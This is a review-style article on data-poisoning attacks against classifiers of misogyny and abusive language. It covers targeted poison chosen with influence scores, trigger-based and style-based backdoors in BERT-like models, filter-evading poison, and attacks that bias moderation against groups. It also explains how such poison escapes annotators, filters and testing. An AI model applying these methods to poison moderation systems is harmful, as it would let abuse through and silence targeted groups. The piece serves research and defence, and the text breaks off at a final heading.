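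Clean retraining doesn't show whether the attacker's choice of examples mattered, because any 30 extra comments labelled "not misogynistic" make a classifier slightly more lenient. The control is to add 30 random comments with the same label, and to paraphrase them too if the attacker paraphrases. If 3 of the 20 targets flip with the random comments, those three flips can't be attributed to the method for choosing poison examples. They are still a problem for the platform, and one that is easier to exploit, since random comments require no knowledge of the training data.

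Measuring an attack's success rate reliably requires several random seeds for selecting the poisoned data as well as for training. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models, repeated attacks with three random selections of poisoned data. The median standard error was 5.1 percentage points, but some settings varied much more. One had an average success rate of 64% with a standard deviation of 16 points, apparently because the wording of a few poisoned examples made a large difference.

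The choice of targets can also distort the result. A comment with a score of 0.52 will fall below a threshold of 0.5 after almost any change to the training data, so a study full of such comments will show a high success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar problem with images. Two well-known attacks had been tested mostly or only on one fixed pair of categories, such as planes and frogs, and their success rates changed a lot with random pairs. To test what happens when the attacker doesn't know the exact target, they also mirrored the target image, which reduced one attack's success rate from 92% to 7%. The equivalent for comments would be to change a few words of the target after training. This is worth testing because people rarely post an insult exactly as they planned it.

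### Easy and hard targets

Random selection prevents researchers from picking easy targets, but the average can still be misleading. Xu, Zhang and colleagues examined this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026), using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model and training data and could make invisible changes to 1% of the images. Their main attack was gradient matching, which alters the poison images so that their gradients push the model towards misclassifying the target.

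They first attacked 100 images of planes. For each image they tried to produce all nine wrong labels, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to that average. Of the 900 combinations of image and wrong label, 58.67% succeeded in all eight runs, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their runs.

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which targets are easy without running any attacks. Their idea was that a model's predictions for a vulnerable image already waver during clean training. To measure this, they trained *M* models from different random starting weights for *N* epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the prediction for the target after each epoch. The ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, is the share of correct predictions:

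EPA = number of correct predictions / (M × N)

With 100 models and 40 epochs, each image gets 4,000 predictions. One car had an EPA of 0.9988, meaning the models had almost never misclassified it. Attacks on that car succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 90% for a car with an EPA of 0.68. If the correct label is unknown, the share of predictions that chose the most common label can be used instead of the share that were correct.

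They then picked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each category, and ran 72,000 attacks on them. The table shows some of these results and some from smaller experiments.

| Experiment | Poison share | Success, high EPA | Success, low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes, gradient matching | 1% | 47% | 94% |
| Dogs, gradient matching | 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| Only last layer trained, feature collision | 1% | 1% | 28% |
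| Only last layer trained, bullseye polytope | 1% | 50% | 95% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories), gradient matching | 0.05% | 66% | 25% |

Errors that the model makes without any poison explain at most a small part of the gap for low-EPA images. Such an error produces only one of the nine wrong labels, and the attacks aimed at all nine. When Xu and colleagues trained only the last layer, they also restricted the targets to images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, and the gap remained. The problem would be much more serious with two labels, because a misogynistic comment that the clean classifier already misses would count as a successful attack every time.

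In a test with ten images per group, raising the share of poison from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on hard, high-EPA targets only from 64% to 73%. The model's final confidence could not replace EPA as a measure of difficulty. Some images with a lower EPA ended training with 99.99% confidence in the right label, yet attacks on them succeeded 91% of the time. Choosing targets with scores far from the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that they are hard.

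EPA gives the same value whichever wrong label the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues added two measures that take the label into account. The poisoning distance, δ, is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes the clean model give the target the attacker's label. In the three-word classifier from the previous section, the target comment had a probability of 0.73, and its δ is 0.68. If its probability had been 0.99, δ would be 2.3. The second measure, τ, is the minimum poison budget for the model to be able to settle at the weights that step produces. It depends on how strongly the clean data would pull the weights back after the step. Other weights might misclassify the target with less poison, so an attack with a budget below τ could still succeed.

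For these tests, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 image-label combinations because the clean model already predicted the attacker's label. They then compared the easiest and hardest wrong label for each of the ten categories. Both δ and τ ranked the two correctly in eight categories, though the values for individual images varied more than the averages differed.

EPA is better at finding extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for one attack but only −0.14 for gradient matching, which explains about 2% of the variation. The second correlation is too weak to be useful for individual images, although Xu and colleagues take both as support for their measure. EPA failed altogether on TinyImageNet, and in the experiment in the table, the low-EPA images were harder to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect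 that 500 training images per category were too few for the models to learn stable predictions.

They tested only image classifiers. Their method should be easy to try on comments, but developers often fine-tune a text classifier for just a few epochs. Each training run would therefore provide fewer predictions, and a researcher would need many runs.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, because an average can overstate the strength of an attack that works only on easy ones. This is a good way to compare attacks, but a platform also needs to know the success rate for easy targets. Someone who wants to get one particular sentence past the filter may have a hard target, but someone who only wants to insult a woman can write ten versions and poison the training data for the easiest. If that version already gets through in many training runs on clean data, the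 attacker may not need any poison.

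## What did the misogyny-detection study do and find?

Enneifer and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect online misogyny. United Nations University's *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny* (2026) describes online misogyny as hostility, contempt or hatred towards women, expressed through digital technology. It cites research in which 73% of young people said they had witnessed it. Developers can train these classifiers on public datasets, and some features of the datasets would help an attacker hide a few extra comments in them.

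### Two public datasets

Guest, Vidgen and colleagues collected posts and comments from Reddit for *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (2021). They started with 12 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that earlier studies had identified as misogynistic, and added 22 recommended by their moderators. Some of the additions merely discuss women or misogyny, such as a forum for questions to feminists and a support group for people who have left a misogynistic community. A classifier trained only on these forums might recognise only their kind of misogyny, so the researchers also took threads from 71 randomly chosen subreddits.

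*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger dataset built for a competition in detecting sexism. Half of the comments come from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network that presents itself as a free-speech rival to Twitter and Facebook. The Reddit half covers the "manosphere", a loose group of communities that includes men's rights activists, pick-up artists and incels ("involuntary celibates"), men who resent women because they can't find a partner.

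| | Guest and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 34 selected and 71 random subreddits | 24 subreddits and Gab |
| Period | February to May 2020 | August 2016 to October 2018 |
| Size | 6,383 posts and comments | 20,000 comments |
| Positive labels | 8.1% misogynistic | 24% sexist |
| Annotators | 6, trained; two or three per entry | 19, trained, all women; three per entry |
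| Disagreements | Weekly meetings until consensus | Decision by experts |

Neither dataset shows how common misogyny is. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse of all kinds could make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of what people post. A random sample of 20,000 comments might contain only 20 to 200 abusive ones, and even fewer sexist ones. To find enough examples, Kirk and colleagues searched with keywords, Perspective's scores and their own classifier.

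The datasets also differ in what they count as sexism or misogyny. Kirk and colleagues chose sexism rather than misogyny because it includes subtle prejudice, such as a compliment that implies women are helpless. Guest and colleagues give a remark that calls a woman dumb, using a slang word for "woman", as an example of a misogynistic personal attack. But Kirk and colleagues say annotators are wrong to label a comment sexist because it calls one particular woman stupid, since the insult isn't about her gender.

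A developer who merges such datasets will have similar comments with opposite labels. Kirk and colleagues merged seven older datasets, including the one by Guest and colleagues, to train the classifier they used in their search. In a merged dataset, some comments are probably already opponents of others, even without an attacker.

Guest and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on 80% of their entries and tested it on the rest. The version that caught the most misogyny found 52 of 103 misogynistic entries and wrongly flagged 86 of the 1,174 others. Another version had an accuracy of 93%, but a model that never flags anything would have reached 92% on the same test. Even the first version missed about half of the misogynistic entries without any poisoning, so a poisoning study that picked its targets from all 103 would start with an attack success rate of about 50%.

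The systems in the 2023 competition did much better. The best one had a macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments, of 0.87. BERT's macro-F1 in the earlier study works out to 0.69. The competitors probably benefited from both newer models and more training examples, with 3,398 sexist comments compared with about 410 misogynistic ones in the earlier study.

### Why poison is hard to notice in this data

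If an attacker added 30 comments labelled "not misogynistic" to the training data of Guest and colleagues, that label's share would rise only from 91.89% to 91.94%, because about 4,690 comments already have it. Adding 30 comments labelled "misogynistic" would enlarge that class by 7%, which someone might notice. People who check labels by hand may also concentrate on the few comments labelled "misogynistic" and so never see poison with the other label. Testing is also unlikely to reveal the attack, because missing one more of the 103 misogynistic test comments would change the result by far less than the test's random error.

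The scarcity of positive examples also makes it easier to change a prediction, because the training data may contain few correctly labelled comments similar to the target. Guest and colleagues report that BERT missed a comment in which a man looks forward to beating a woman. They explain that the model can't recognise a specific description of violence without having seen other uses of the phrase.

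Giving rare positives more weight in training, a common remedy for class imbalance, should make this kind of poisoning harder. In the BERT version that caught half of the misogyny, Guest and colleagues multiplied the loss on each misogynistic training comment by about 11, the ratio of other comments to misogynistic ones in their data. If a misogynistic comment and a poison comment labelled harmless have errors of the same size, the misogynistic one then changes the model's weights about 11 times as much. The drawback is that only 38% of that model's flags were correct, compared with 67% without the extra weight.

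#### Disputed labels

Trained annotators often disagree about misogyny. In the dataset of Guest and colleagues, their agreement on whether an entry was misogynistic had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.484 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is easier to understand as a probability. If annotators call a share *p* of the entries misogynistic and their kappa is κ, the chance that a second annotator confirms a first one's "misogynistic" is

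p + κ(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.081, the share in the final dataset, the chance of confirmation is 53% for "misogynistic" and 96% for "not misogynistic". The annotators' first labels may have included more misogyny than the final ones, but even if *p* were 0.2, the chance of confirming a "misogynistic" label would be only 59%. So when a reviewer finds a comment that looks misogynistic but is labelled "not misogynistic", honest disagreement is a plausible explanation.

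Some categories were much harder to label consistently than others. Agreement was highest for misogynistic insults, with a kappa of 0.559, and lowest for misogynistic personal attacks, with 0.145. It was also low, at 0.179, for counter speech (comments that challenge someone else's misogyny). Annotators initially gave 149 entries this label, but only ten kept it after the weekly meetings. One annotator had assigned 39% of the original counter-speech labels.

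Careful labeling doesn't remove all errors. Two of the researchers on the 2023 competition examined 100 test comments that all ten of the best systems had misclassified. They judged that the systems were right and the label was wrong in 24 cases, although they considered nine of these debatable. The error rate in the whole dataset is probably lower, because comments that every system misclassifies tend to be difficult for people too.

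Less careful procedures can produce far worse labels. Kirk and colleagues gave a deliberately difficult set of 200 comments to 176 paid online crowdworkers, with seven labeling each comment. The majority vote was correct for 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the non-sexist ones, so the crowdworkers labeled almost everything sexist. The trained annotators' majority vote was correct for 96% of all 200 comments.

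#### New slang

*Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (2023) notes that incel communities invent many new words, and that training on data from their forums would help classifiers recognise them. In the Reddit dataset, one of the most common insults was an ordinary first name that incels use for attractive women they consider out of reach. The singular and plural forms together appeared in 45 labels, slightly more than the most frequent conventional slur. BERT missed six uses of the name in the test set.

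A moderator who doesn't know this usage would see a harmless comment about someone with that name. A mislabelled comment in forum slang could therefore look like clean data to reviewers who don't know the slang. New words also appear in few training comments, so there is little clean data to counteract poison that contains them.

*Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that a general toxicity classifier would find such comments. The researchers trained one language model on posts from r/Incels, which Reddit banned in 2017, and another on posts from r/ForeverAlone, a less misogynistic forum about loneliness. They scored text from both models with an open-source toxicity classifier. The r/Incels model scored worse on one measure and better on another, while a list of words compiled by experts on misogyny showed the expected difference. The researchers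 call these results preliminary, and they tested text written by models rather than by people.

They also had an accident that resembled poisoning. Two posts from r/Incels imitated a scream by repeating one letter several thousand times. After training on the forum's posts, the model started everything it wrote with that letter and tended to keep repeating it. The researchers cut the screams to 20 characters and retrained the model. The two posts made up about 0.01% of the roughly 16,000 in the dataset, but a larger share of the text because they were so long. Unlike a targeted attack, this failure was impossible to overlook because it ruined all of the model's output.

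### The attack

Before the study by Enneifer and colleagues, attacks on text models often relied on a trigger, a word or phrase that makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. For example, in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 poison examples to the training data of a model that rates texts as positive or negative. The model then frequently rated texts as positive if they contained "James Bond". The researchers used the model's gradients to construct poison examples that didn't mention the name.

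Enneifer and colleagues add copies or paraphrases of the target's opponents to the training set. They use no trigger and construct no artificial text. They probably found the opponents with TracIn and produced the paraphrases with generative AI, since the paper lists both as keywords.

Enneifer and colleagues weren't the first to use influence scores to select data for a poisoning attack. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) uses them to find the training examples with the greatest effect on a summarization model, and then alters those examples. This requires write access to other people's data. Someone who can only contribute new comments could still carry out Enneifer and colleagues' attack, if the platform trains on those comments.

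#### What an opponent looks like

The correct label for the earlier example, a comment that a presenter is too stupid to explain engineering because she is a woman, is "misogynistic". In a logistic regression based on word counts, the TracIn value for two comments with the same label can't be negative, because the model's errors on them have the same sign. An opponent of the presenter comment must therefore have the label "not misogynistic". There may be exceptions in neural networks, where the numbers that represent a comment can be negative.

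A comment with that label could be harmless and correctly labelled, but wrongly treated by the model as likely abuse, like the objection in the three-word example. Real classifiers often make this mistake. In the study by Guest and colleagues, at least 83 of the 86 comments that BERT wrongly flagged referred to women in some way. Kirk and colleagues found that even the best systems in their competition sometimes flagged comments objecting to sexism. A reply that defends the presenter could therefore be a strong opponent of the original insult.

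Such a reply is useful training data because it helps the classifier learn not to flag people who defend women, and it would be odd to call it malicious. But it is poison here because the attacker picked it for its effect on how the classifier treats one insult and added it several times.

An opponent could also be a misogynistic comment that an annotator mislabelled. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) shows that such errors can change a prediction. The study trained a simple linear model on a hate-speech dataset of 9,632 examples, after giving 1,000 of them the wrong label. For two test comments that the model misclassified, the study then searched for a small set of training examples that would have changed the prediction if they had been labelled correctly. In both cases, it found mislabelled comments that closely resembled the test comment. Two cases in a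 dataset with so many artificial errors are weak evidence of how often this happens. But if the opponents are mislabelled, an attacker who copies them also copies the annotator's mistakes, so the attack isn't a clean-label one.

Enneifer and colleagues do not say in their abstract which labels the added comments had or how many of those labels were correct. Poison is harder for a moderator to find when its labels are correct, because an attentive reader who knows the slang can spot a mislabelled insult but would see nothing wrong with a correctly labelled objection to sexism.

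#### Copies and paraphrases

Exact copies reinforce each other fully, but they are easy to remove. Kirk and colleagues deleted duplicates when they cleaned their data, along with empty entries and comments in other languages. Any developer who does the same before training will delete exact copies, even without suspecting an attack.

Paraphrases survive that step, though rewording can change how the model processes a comment. They may not survive a stricter filter. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* also removed posts that were nearly identical to others, which reduced its r/Incels data from 19,068 posts to 16,204. A filter like this would probably catch a paraphrase that changes two words, but not one that says the same thing in a new sentence. About 15% of the posts were near-copies of others, so repetition is normal in such a forum, and a moderator could hardly treat it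 as a sign of poisoning.

### What the researchers found

Enneifer and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets. They report that a small fraction of malicious examples is "possibly sufficient" to change the classification of a target, that performance on other comments hardly changes, and that the attack transfers to different models.

The abstract gives no success rates, poison budgets or F1 scores for these results. It also doesn't name the datasets or models, or explain how the researchers chose their targets. It is therefore unclear from the abstract whether the attack works on nearly every comment or only on some, whether paraphrases work as well as copies, and whether the study used either of the datasets described above.

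The finding about clean performance is credible, but it is little evidence of how strong the attack was, because with a single target and a small budget, accuracy would barely change whether or not the attack worked.

How small "a small fraction" is also depends on the size of the training set and on what the fraction is compared with. In a training set of 5,100 comments with 8.1% misogyny, 1% poison is 51 comments, which equals about an eighth of the number of misogynistic comments. In the 14,000 training comments of the 2023 competition, 1% would be 140.

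The success rate probably depends heavily on the choice of targets, as it did in Xu and colleagues' work on images. If the unpoisoned classifier is as weak as the BERT model in the Reddit study, it already misclassifies many comments without an attack. The abstract mentions no control using clean retraining or random comments, so readers can't tell how much the opponents contributed to the success rate.

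Transfer to other models would be the most worrying result. How serious it is depends on how much the models differed and whether they shared training data, but the abstract gives neither detail.

### How realistic is the attack?

Enneifer and colleagues call their strategy realistic, and in some ways it is, because the poison consists of ordinary comments and the target can be any sentence. But a person who only wanted to post abuse would still have to meet several demanding conditions.

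Opponents are specific to a particular text, so the attacker must first write the target comment, then find its opponents, get them into the training data, wait for the platform to retrain the classifier, and post the comment. The abstract mentions no test with a slightly reworded target.

This order of events suits a prepared text that someone wants to post repeatedly, such as a message a group plans to send to many women, better than it suits spontaneous abuse, such as an angry reply. Many spontaneous insults evade detection without the attack. Guest and colleagues found that BERT often missed misogyny that made sense only in the context of earlier comments in the thread, which the model didn't see.

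The attacker also needs training comments to search and a model to rank them. These are not very hard to get if the classifier was trained only on public data. The Reddit dataset, for example, is freely available and shows which entries belong to the training set and which to the test set, so anyone can train a similar model. If the classifier was trained on a platform's private data, an outsider would need substitutes for both the data and the model. Garima and colleagues warn that using TracIn correctly takes judgement in choosing checkpoints and layers and in interpreting the results.

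The added comments must also receive the right labels. In an experiment, a researcher can add a comment to the training set with its label, but on a platform, a moderator or annotator may judge the new copy independently of the original. If they label it "misogynistic", the copy raises the target's score instead of lowering it.

Suppose the attacker adds 30 similar comments and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so that either label would produce an error of the same size. If annotators label 18 as harmless and 12 as misogynistic, the 30 comments have the net effect of only six poison comments. With the class weights that Guest and colleagues used, each comment labelled misogynistic counts about 11 times as much, so three of them would outweigh 27 labelled harmless. Crowdworkers like those in the test by Kirk and colleagues would have labelled nearly all 30 as sexist.

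An attacker can avoid most of this uncertainty by using plainly harmless comments, but these tend to be weaker opponents than the borderline comments on which annotators disagree. Objections to sexism may be the exception, since some of them confuse a classifier even though a careful reader understands them at once.

Even a successful attack may not last. Once the target comment is online, users can report it and moderators can remove it by hand. If the platform then adds the comment to the training data with the label "misogynistic", the comment will counteract the poison, because TracIn calculates a comment's influence on itself by multiplying its gradient by itself, which always gives a positive result. The comment is therefore its own proponent, and usually a strong one if the model currently misclassifies it. To keep the same sentence online after the next retraining, the attacker would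 have to add more poison, and a new sentence would need a new search for opponents.

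## What other poisoning attacks work on classifiers of abusive language?

An attacker using Enneifer and colleagues' method has to repeat the attack for every new target comment. A backdoor attack avoids this, because the attacker can add the trigger to any comment. Other attacks change how a classifier treats everything written about a person or a group, and some make it flag harmless comments instead of missing abuse. Researchers have tested many of these attacks only on film or restaurant reviews, not on abusive language.

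### How a backdoor works

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a small logistic regression has weights of 0.6 for "stupid", 0.4 for "woman" and 0 for a rare word, the attacker's trigger. The training data contain a comment with the words "stupid" and "woman", labelled abusive. The attacker adds a copy that includes the trigger and is labelled harmless. At first the model gives both comments a 0.73 probability of being abusive. After ten training steps on the pair, at a learning rate of 0.5, the probability falls to 0.69 for the comment without the trigger and to 0.25 for the one with it.

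The two comments differ only in the trigger word, so the model can fit both labels only by giving that word a strongly negative weight, which reaches −1.9 after ten steps. This weight also applies to comments the model has never seen, so adding the trigger would push any comment with a probability of up to 0.87 below a threshold of 0.5. Neural networks learn similar shortcuts because the trigger predicts the labels of the poison examples better than their content does.

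Ordinary tests miss the shortcut because they rarely contain the trigger. If one in 10,000 normal comments contains it, a test set of 1,000 comments has a 90% chance of not containing it.

### Names and concepts as triggers

Attackers who use a secret code word as a trigger have to write it into their own comments. Wallace and colleagues instead chose trigger phrases that other people already use, such as the title of a James Bond film. On a platform, an attacker could use a politician's name as the trigger. Depending on which label the attacker links to her name, the classifier would then let through insults that mention her or flag harmless discussion of her, even if the people writing those comments knew nothing about the attack.

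For each of three phrases, Wallace and colleagues added 50 poison examples (0.07%) to 67,439 training texts from film reviews. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and tested it on 100 negative sentences containing the phrase. When the poison contained the phrase, the model classified all 100 sentences as positive for each of the three phrases. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

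A defender who noticed the strange ratings could find this poison by searching for the phrase, but that wouldn't find the concealed poison described earlier. To make the concealed version, Wallace and colleagues started with negative sentences about the film and replaced one word fragment at a time, choosing replacements that kept the attack effective, until no part of the title was left. With 50 of these examples, the success rate for the James Bond title was 49%, so concealment roughly halved the effect. It also left garbled sentences labelled "positive", which a search would miss but a reader would probably notice.

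They tried three defences against their own attack:

- **Stopping training early.** The model's accuracy rose much faster during training than the attack's success rate, so a shorter training run limited the damage at some cost in accuracy. But a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success and so can't tell when to stop.
- **Looking for odd sentences.** They ranked 6,970 training sentences by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The 622 most surprising sentences included only 18 of the 50 poison examples, partly because many genuine reviews are also oddly written. Online comments, with their slang and typing errors, would probably make this harder still.
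- **Looking for sentences close to the errors.** They ranked training sentences by how similar the model's internal numbers for them were to those for misclassified test sentences. This found 42 of the 50, but only after 1,555 sentences, and the defender must already know some texts that activate the backdoor.

*Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2020) used a concept as the trigger. Its autoencoder is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and back into a sentence. The researchers averaged the numbers for restaurant reviews containing the word "Asian", mixed this average into the numbers for other positive reviews, and turned the results back into text. The new reviews praised Asian food, but the researchers labelled them negative. In a second version, they used the word "waitress" to represent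 women.

With 1% poison, the success rate was above 80%, compared with less than 10% for a classifier trained on clean data. It started to drop when the poison was reduced to about 0.2% for "Asian" and 0.05% for "waitress". By majority vote, five people judged 29% of a sample of the generated "Asian" reviews and 61% of the "waitress" ones to be natural, compared with 96% of real reviews. The autoencoder also generated the test reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier would rate a genuine review of an Asian restaurant as negative.

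Chan and colleagues also attacked models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with success rates above 99% on one dataset. But a BERT model trained on clean data labeled 54.5% of the same generated texts "contradiction", one of the attacker's target labels. For that label, the poison accounts for less than half of the success rate.

### Backdoors designed to pass inspection

Anyone who reads the training data may notice garbled sentences and wrong labels. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) made clean-label poison with a much less obvious trigger, a single trait of writing style, such as slightly old-fashioned diction. They had a large language model rewrite film reviews with this trait and a positive opinion, and gave them the correct label, "positive". The classifier learned to associate the trait with positive reviews, so it also rated negative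 reviews as positive when they were rewritten in the same style. An attacker could poison a moderation classifier with friendly comments in an unusual style, correctly labelled harmless, and later write abuse in that style.

The poison made up 5% of a training set of 6,920 reviews, or about 346 texts. You and Lowd trained a surrogate model on clean data and kept the rewritten texts it was most likely to misclassify, since a larger error produces a larger gradient. Success rates ranged from 72% to 99.8% across five style traits. When they left out the style instruction and only had the reviews paraphrased, the rate was 11%, so paraphrasing alone doesn't explain the result.

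Seven students, all native English speakers, read pages of ten poisoned and ten clean reviews in random order and picked out the ones that stood out. They missed between 45% and 76% of the reviews poisoned with these style traits, compared with between 22% and 54% for the four older attacks that had high success rates. The students knew some reviews were poisoned and had practised finding them, so moderators doing their usual work would probably miss more.

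A large poisoning budget helps the defender, however. Someone who read a tenth of the training set would see about 35 of the 346 poisoned reviews. At the students' detection rates, they would flag between 8 and 19 of these, and would also flag some clean reviews by mistake. This might be enough to reveal a pattern.

The students also checked whether the labels were correct. In one older attack, tested as a clean-label attack, only 18% of the labels matched the sentiment of the text, compared with 93% for clean reviews. Much of that attack's success may therefore have come from wrong labels. Automatic measures of text quality were a poor substitute for readers. One measure gave its highest score to the attack that the students noticed most easily, which inserted the same out-of-place sentence into every review.

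Four automatic defences failed to mitigate the attacks. The most effective, CUBE, works during training and reduced the success rates of the five style traits to between 20% and 44%.

None of You and Lowd's data contained abusive language. Their other datasets were news articles, sorted by topic, and blog posts, sorted by the author's age. The style backdoor in a hate-speech classifier mentioned earlier succeeded only 60% of the time with 10% poison, although it used a different method. Abuse may be harder to disguise with style, because the insults are strong evidence for the correct label.

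#### A backdoor in a classifier of offensive language

Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, tested a classifier of offensive language. They added 50 poison examples (0.4%) to the 13,240 training examples in the OLID dataset. The triggers were names and everyday phrases. Like Wallace and colleagues, they started with sentences containing the trigger and replaced word fragments until the trigger was gone. But at each step they also avoided replacements that made the sentence too improbable under a language model or that resembled the trigger too closely.

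They compared three kinds of poison on ten combinations of model and trigger, before and after applying five automatic filters to the training data:

| Poison added to OLID | Success without filters | Success after filters |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger phrase | 90% to over 99% | 0% to 48% |
| Made with Wallace and colleagues' method | 39% to 87% | 5% to 57% |
| Made with SteganoBackdoor | 79% to over 99% | 57% to over 99% |

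In two tests on OLID, 43 and 45 of the 50 poison examples made with SteganoBackdoor survived the filters. The experiment favoured the defender, because Xue and colleagues removed only the poison that the filters flagged and kept any clean comments flagged by mistake. Most of the filters used thresholds that about 5% of clean examples would exceed, so on OLID each of these filters would wrongly flag roughly 660 clean comments. The filters caught seven poison examples in one test and five in the other.

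The attacker's label was "offensive", so this backdoor gets harmless comments flagged. A company could use it to suppress discussion of its product. Someone who wants to get abuse past the classifier needs the opposite effect, which Xue and colleagues didn't test on OLID. They did get negative film reviews classified as positive, so it's plausible that the attack works in both directions.

The poison is probably easier for people to notice than the results for the filters suggest. The attacker starts with sentences whose content contradicts the label they are given, so on OLID the attacker labels harmless sentences "offensive". This would require control over the labels or very careless annotators. Xue and colleagues measured fluency only with language models, not with human readers. In a toy example in their paper, a sentence about James Bond turns into one that calls a brand of phone a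 bad guy. The new sentence is grammatical, but a person reading the training data might question it.

The attack also depends on knowing which model the platform uses. Poison made for RoBERTa had success rates of 90% to 95% on a separately trained copy of the same model, but only 4% to 11% on models from other families. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into word fragments. This can't be the whole explanation, because their poison also failed to transfer between the smaller and larger versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, which normally share a tokenizer. A platform that keeps its choice of model secret therefore has some protection against this attack.

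### Attacks on groups

A moderation classifier can harm a group of people by flagging harmless comments about them more often than harmless comments about others. In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to cause this deliberately. Their imagined attacker is a spy at a platform who alters its training data on behalf of a competitor. The work dates back to a 2023 preprint, *Beyond Detection*.

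The experiments used two datasets. The first contains 16,672 comments from Jigsaw, a collection of reader comments labelled for toxicity. Of these, 27.4% are toxic, and the groups are Black and white people. The second contains 6,883 tweets labelled for sexism, of which 17.4% are sexist, and the groups are women and men. The attack selects harmless comments linked to the minority group (women, for the tweets), inserts a trigger and changes the label to "abusive". The triggers are short nonsense strings, abbreviations that hint at the group, or misspellings and variants of the group's name. Nonsense strings tended to work best.

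#### Measuring unfairness

Liang and colleagues measure the effect with two gaps. *A* is 1 for comments linked to the minority group and 0 for the others, *Y* is 1 if a comment is really abusive, and Ŷ is 1 if the classifier flags it. The demographic-parity gap is the difference between the shares of comments flagged in the two groups:

ΔDP = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|

The equal-opportunity gap compares only the comments that really are abusive:

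ΔEO = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)|

Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 comments about women and 1,000 about men, and 200 in each group are abusive. It catches 120 of the abusive comments in each group, but it also wrongly flags 80 harmless comments about women and 40 about men. It therefore flags 20% of the comments about women and 16% of those about men, a demographic-parity gap of 4 percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap is zero, although a harmless comment about women is twice as likely to be flagged as one about men.

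The equal-opportunity gap therefore can't measure the harm the attack is meant to cause. A gap calculated only from harmless comments would measure it directly, but the paper doesn't report one. The demographic-parity gap does reflect wrongly flagged comments, but it also changes if one group receives more abuse than the other and the classifier correctly flags it.

#### Results

The researchers attacked classifiers built on BERT, on HateBERT (a version of BERT trained further on abusive text) and on BERT with a method for reducing bias. Each number in the table is an average over five runs, and the gaps are in percentage points.

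| Data and classifier | Accuracy, before and after | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, BERT | 73.6% → 65.2% | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Jigsaw, HateBERT | 75.9% → 66.0% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| Jigsaw, BERT with bias reduction | 72.7% → 64.9% | 1.1 → 10.3 | 1.5 → 11.9 |
| Sexist tweets, BERT | 89.0% → 83.8% | 6.6 → 8.3 | 11.5 → 19.5 |
| Sexist tweets, HateBERT | 89.6% → 83.9% | 7.3 → 12.7 | 12.9 → 15.5 |
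| Sexist tweets, BERT with bias reduction | 87.3% → 75.2% | 10.8 → 19.2 | 10.1 → 16.5 |

On Jigsaw, the attack hardly affected fairness in the two ordinary classifiers. The gaps for HateBERT grew by less than one percentage point, although Liang and colleagues emphasize that this is a relative increase of nearly 50%. In the classifier designed to be fairer, the gaps became roughly eight to ten times as large as before. Its bias reduction offered no protection here and may have made the attack easier.

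The Jigsaw classifiers were also weak before the attack. A model that never flags anything would classify 72.6% of the comments correctly, about as many as the clean BERT classifier. Accuracy fell by 5 to 12 percentage points across the six cases, which an operator who tests a new model before using it would probably notice. The paper nevertheless calls the attack imperceptible, on the grounds that human review is expensive and operators wouldn't know what to look for. It doesn't test the attack on human readers or automatic filters.

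The poisoning ratio is the share of harmless minority-group comments that the attacker alters. Liang and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1 and plotted the results without giving exact values. Both gaps grew as the ratio increased. Accuracy fell most at ratios between about 0.1 and 0.5, and less at higher ratios. They don't state which ratio they used for the results in the table.

Even a ratio of 0.1 can require altering many comments. The Jigsaw training set has about 10,000 comments, of which about 7,300 are harmless. If half of the harmless comments concern the minority group, a ratio of 0.1 means altering about 360 comments, or 3.6% of the training set, and a ratio of 0.5 means altering 18%.

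As the paper describes the algorithm, the final training set leaves out the harmless comments about the minority group that the attacker didn't alter. This may just be a mistake in the description. But if the experiments worked this way too, every remaining training comment about the group was labeled "abusive". That would be a far more drastic change than the ratio suggests, and an outsider who can only add comments couldn't make it.

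#### Is the trigger necessary?

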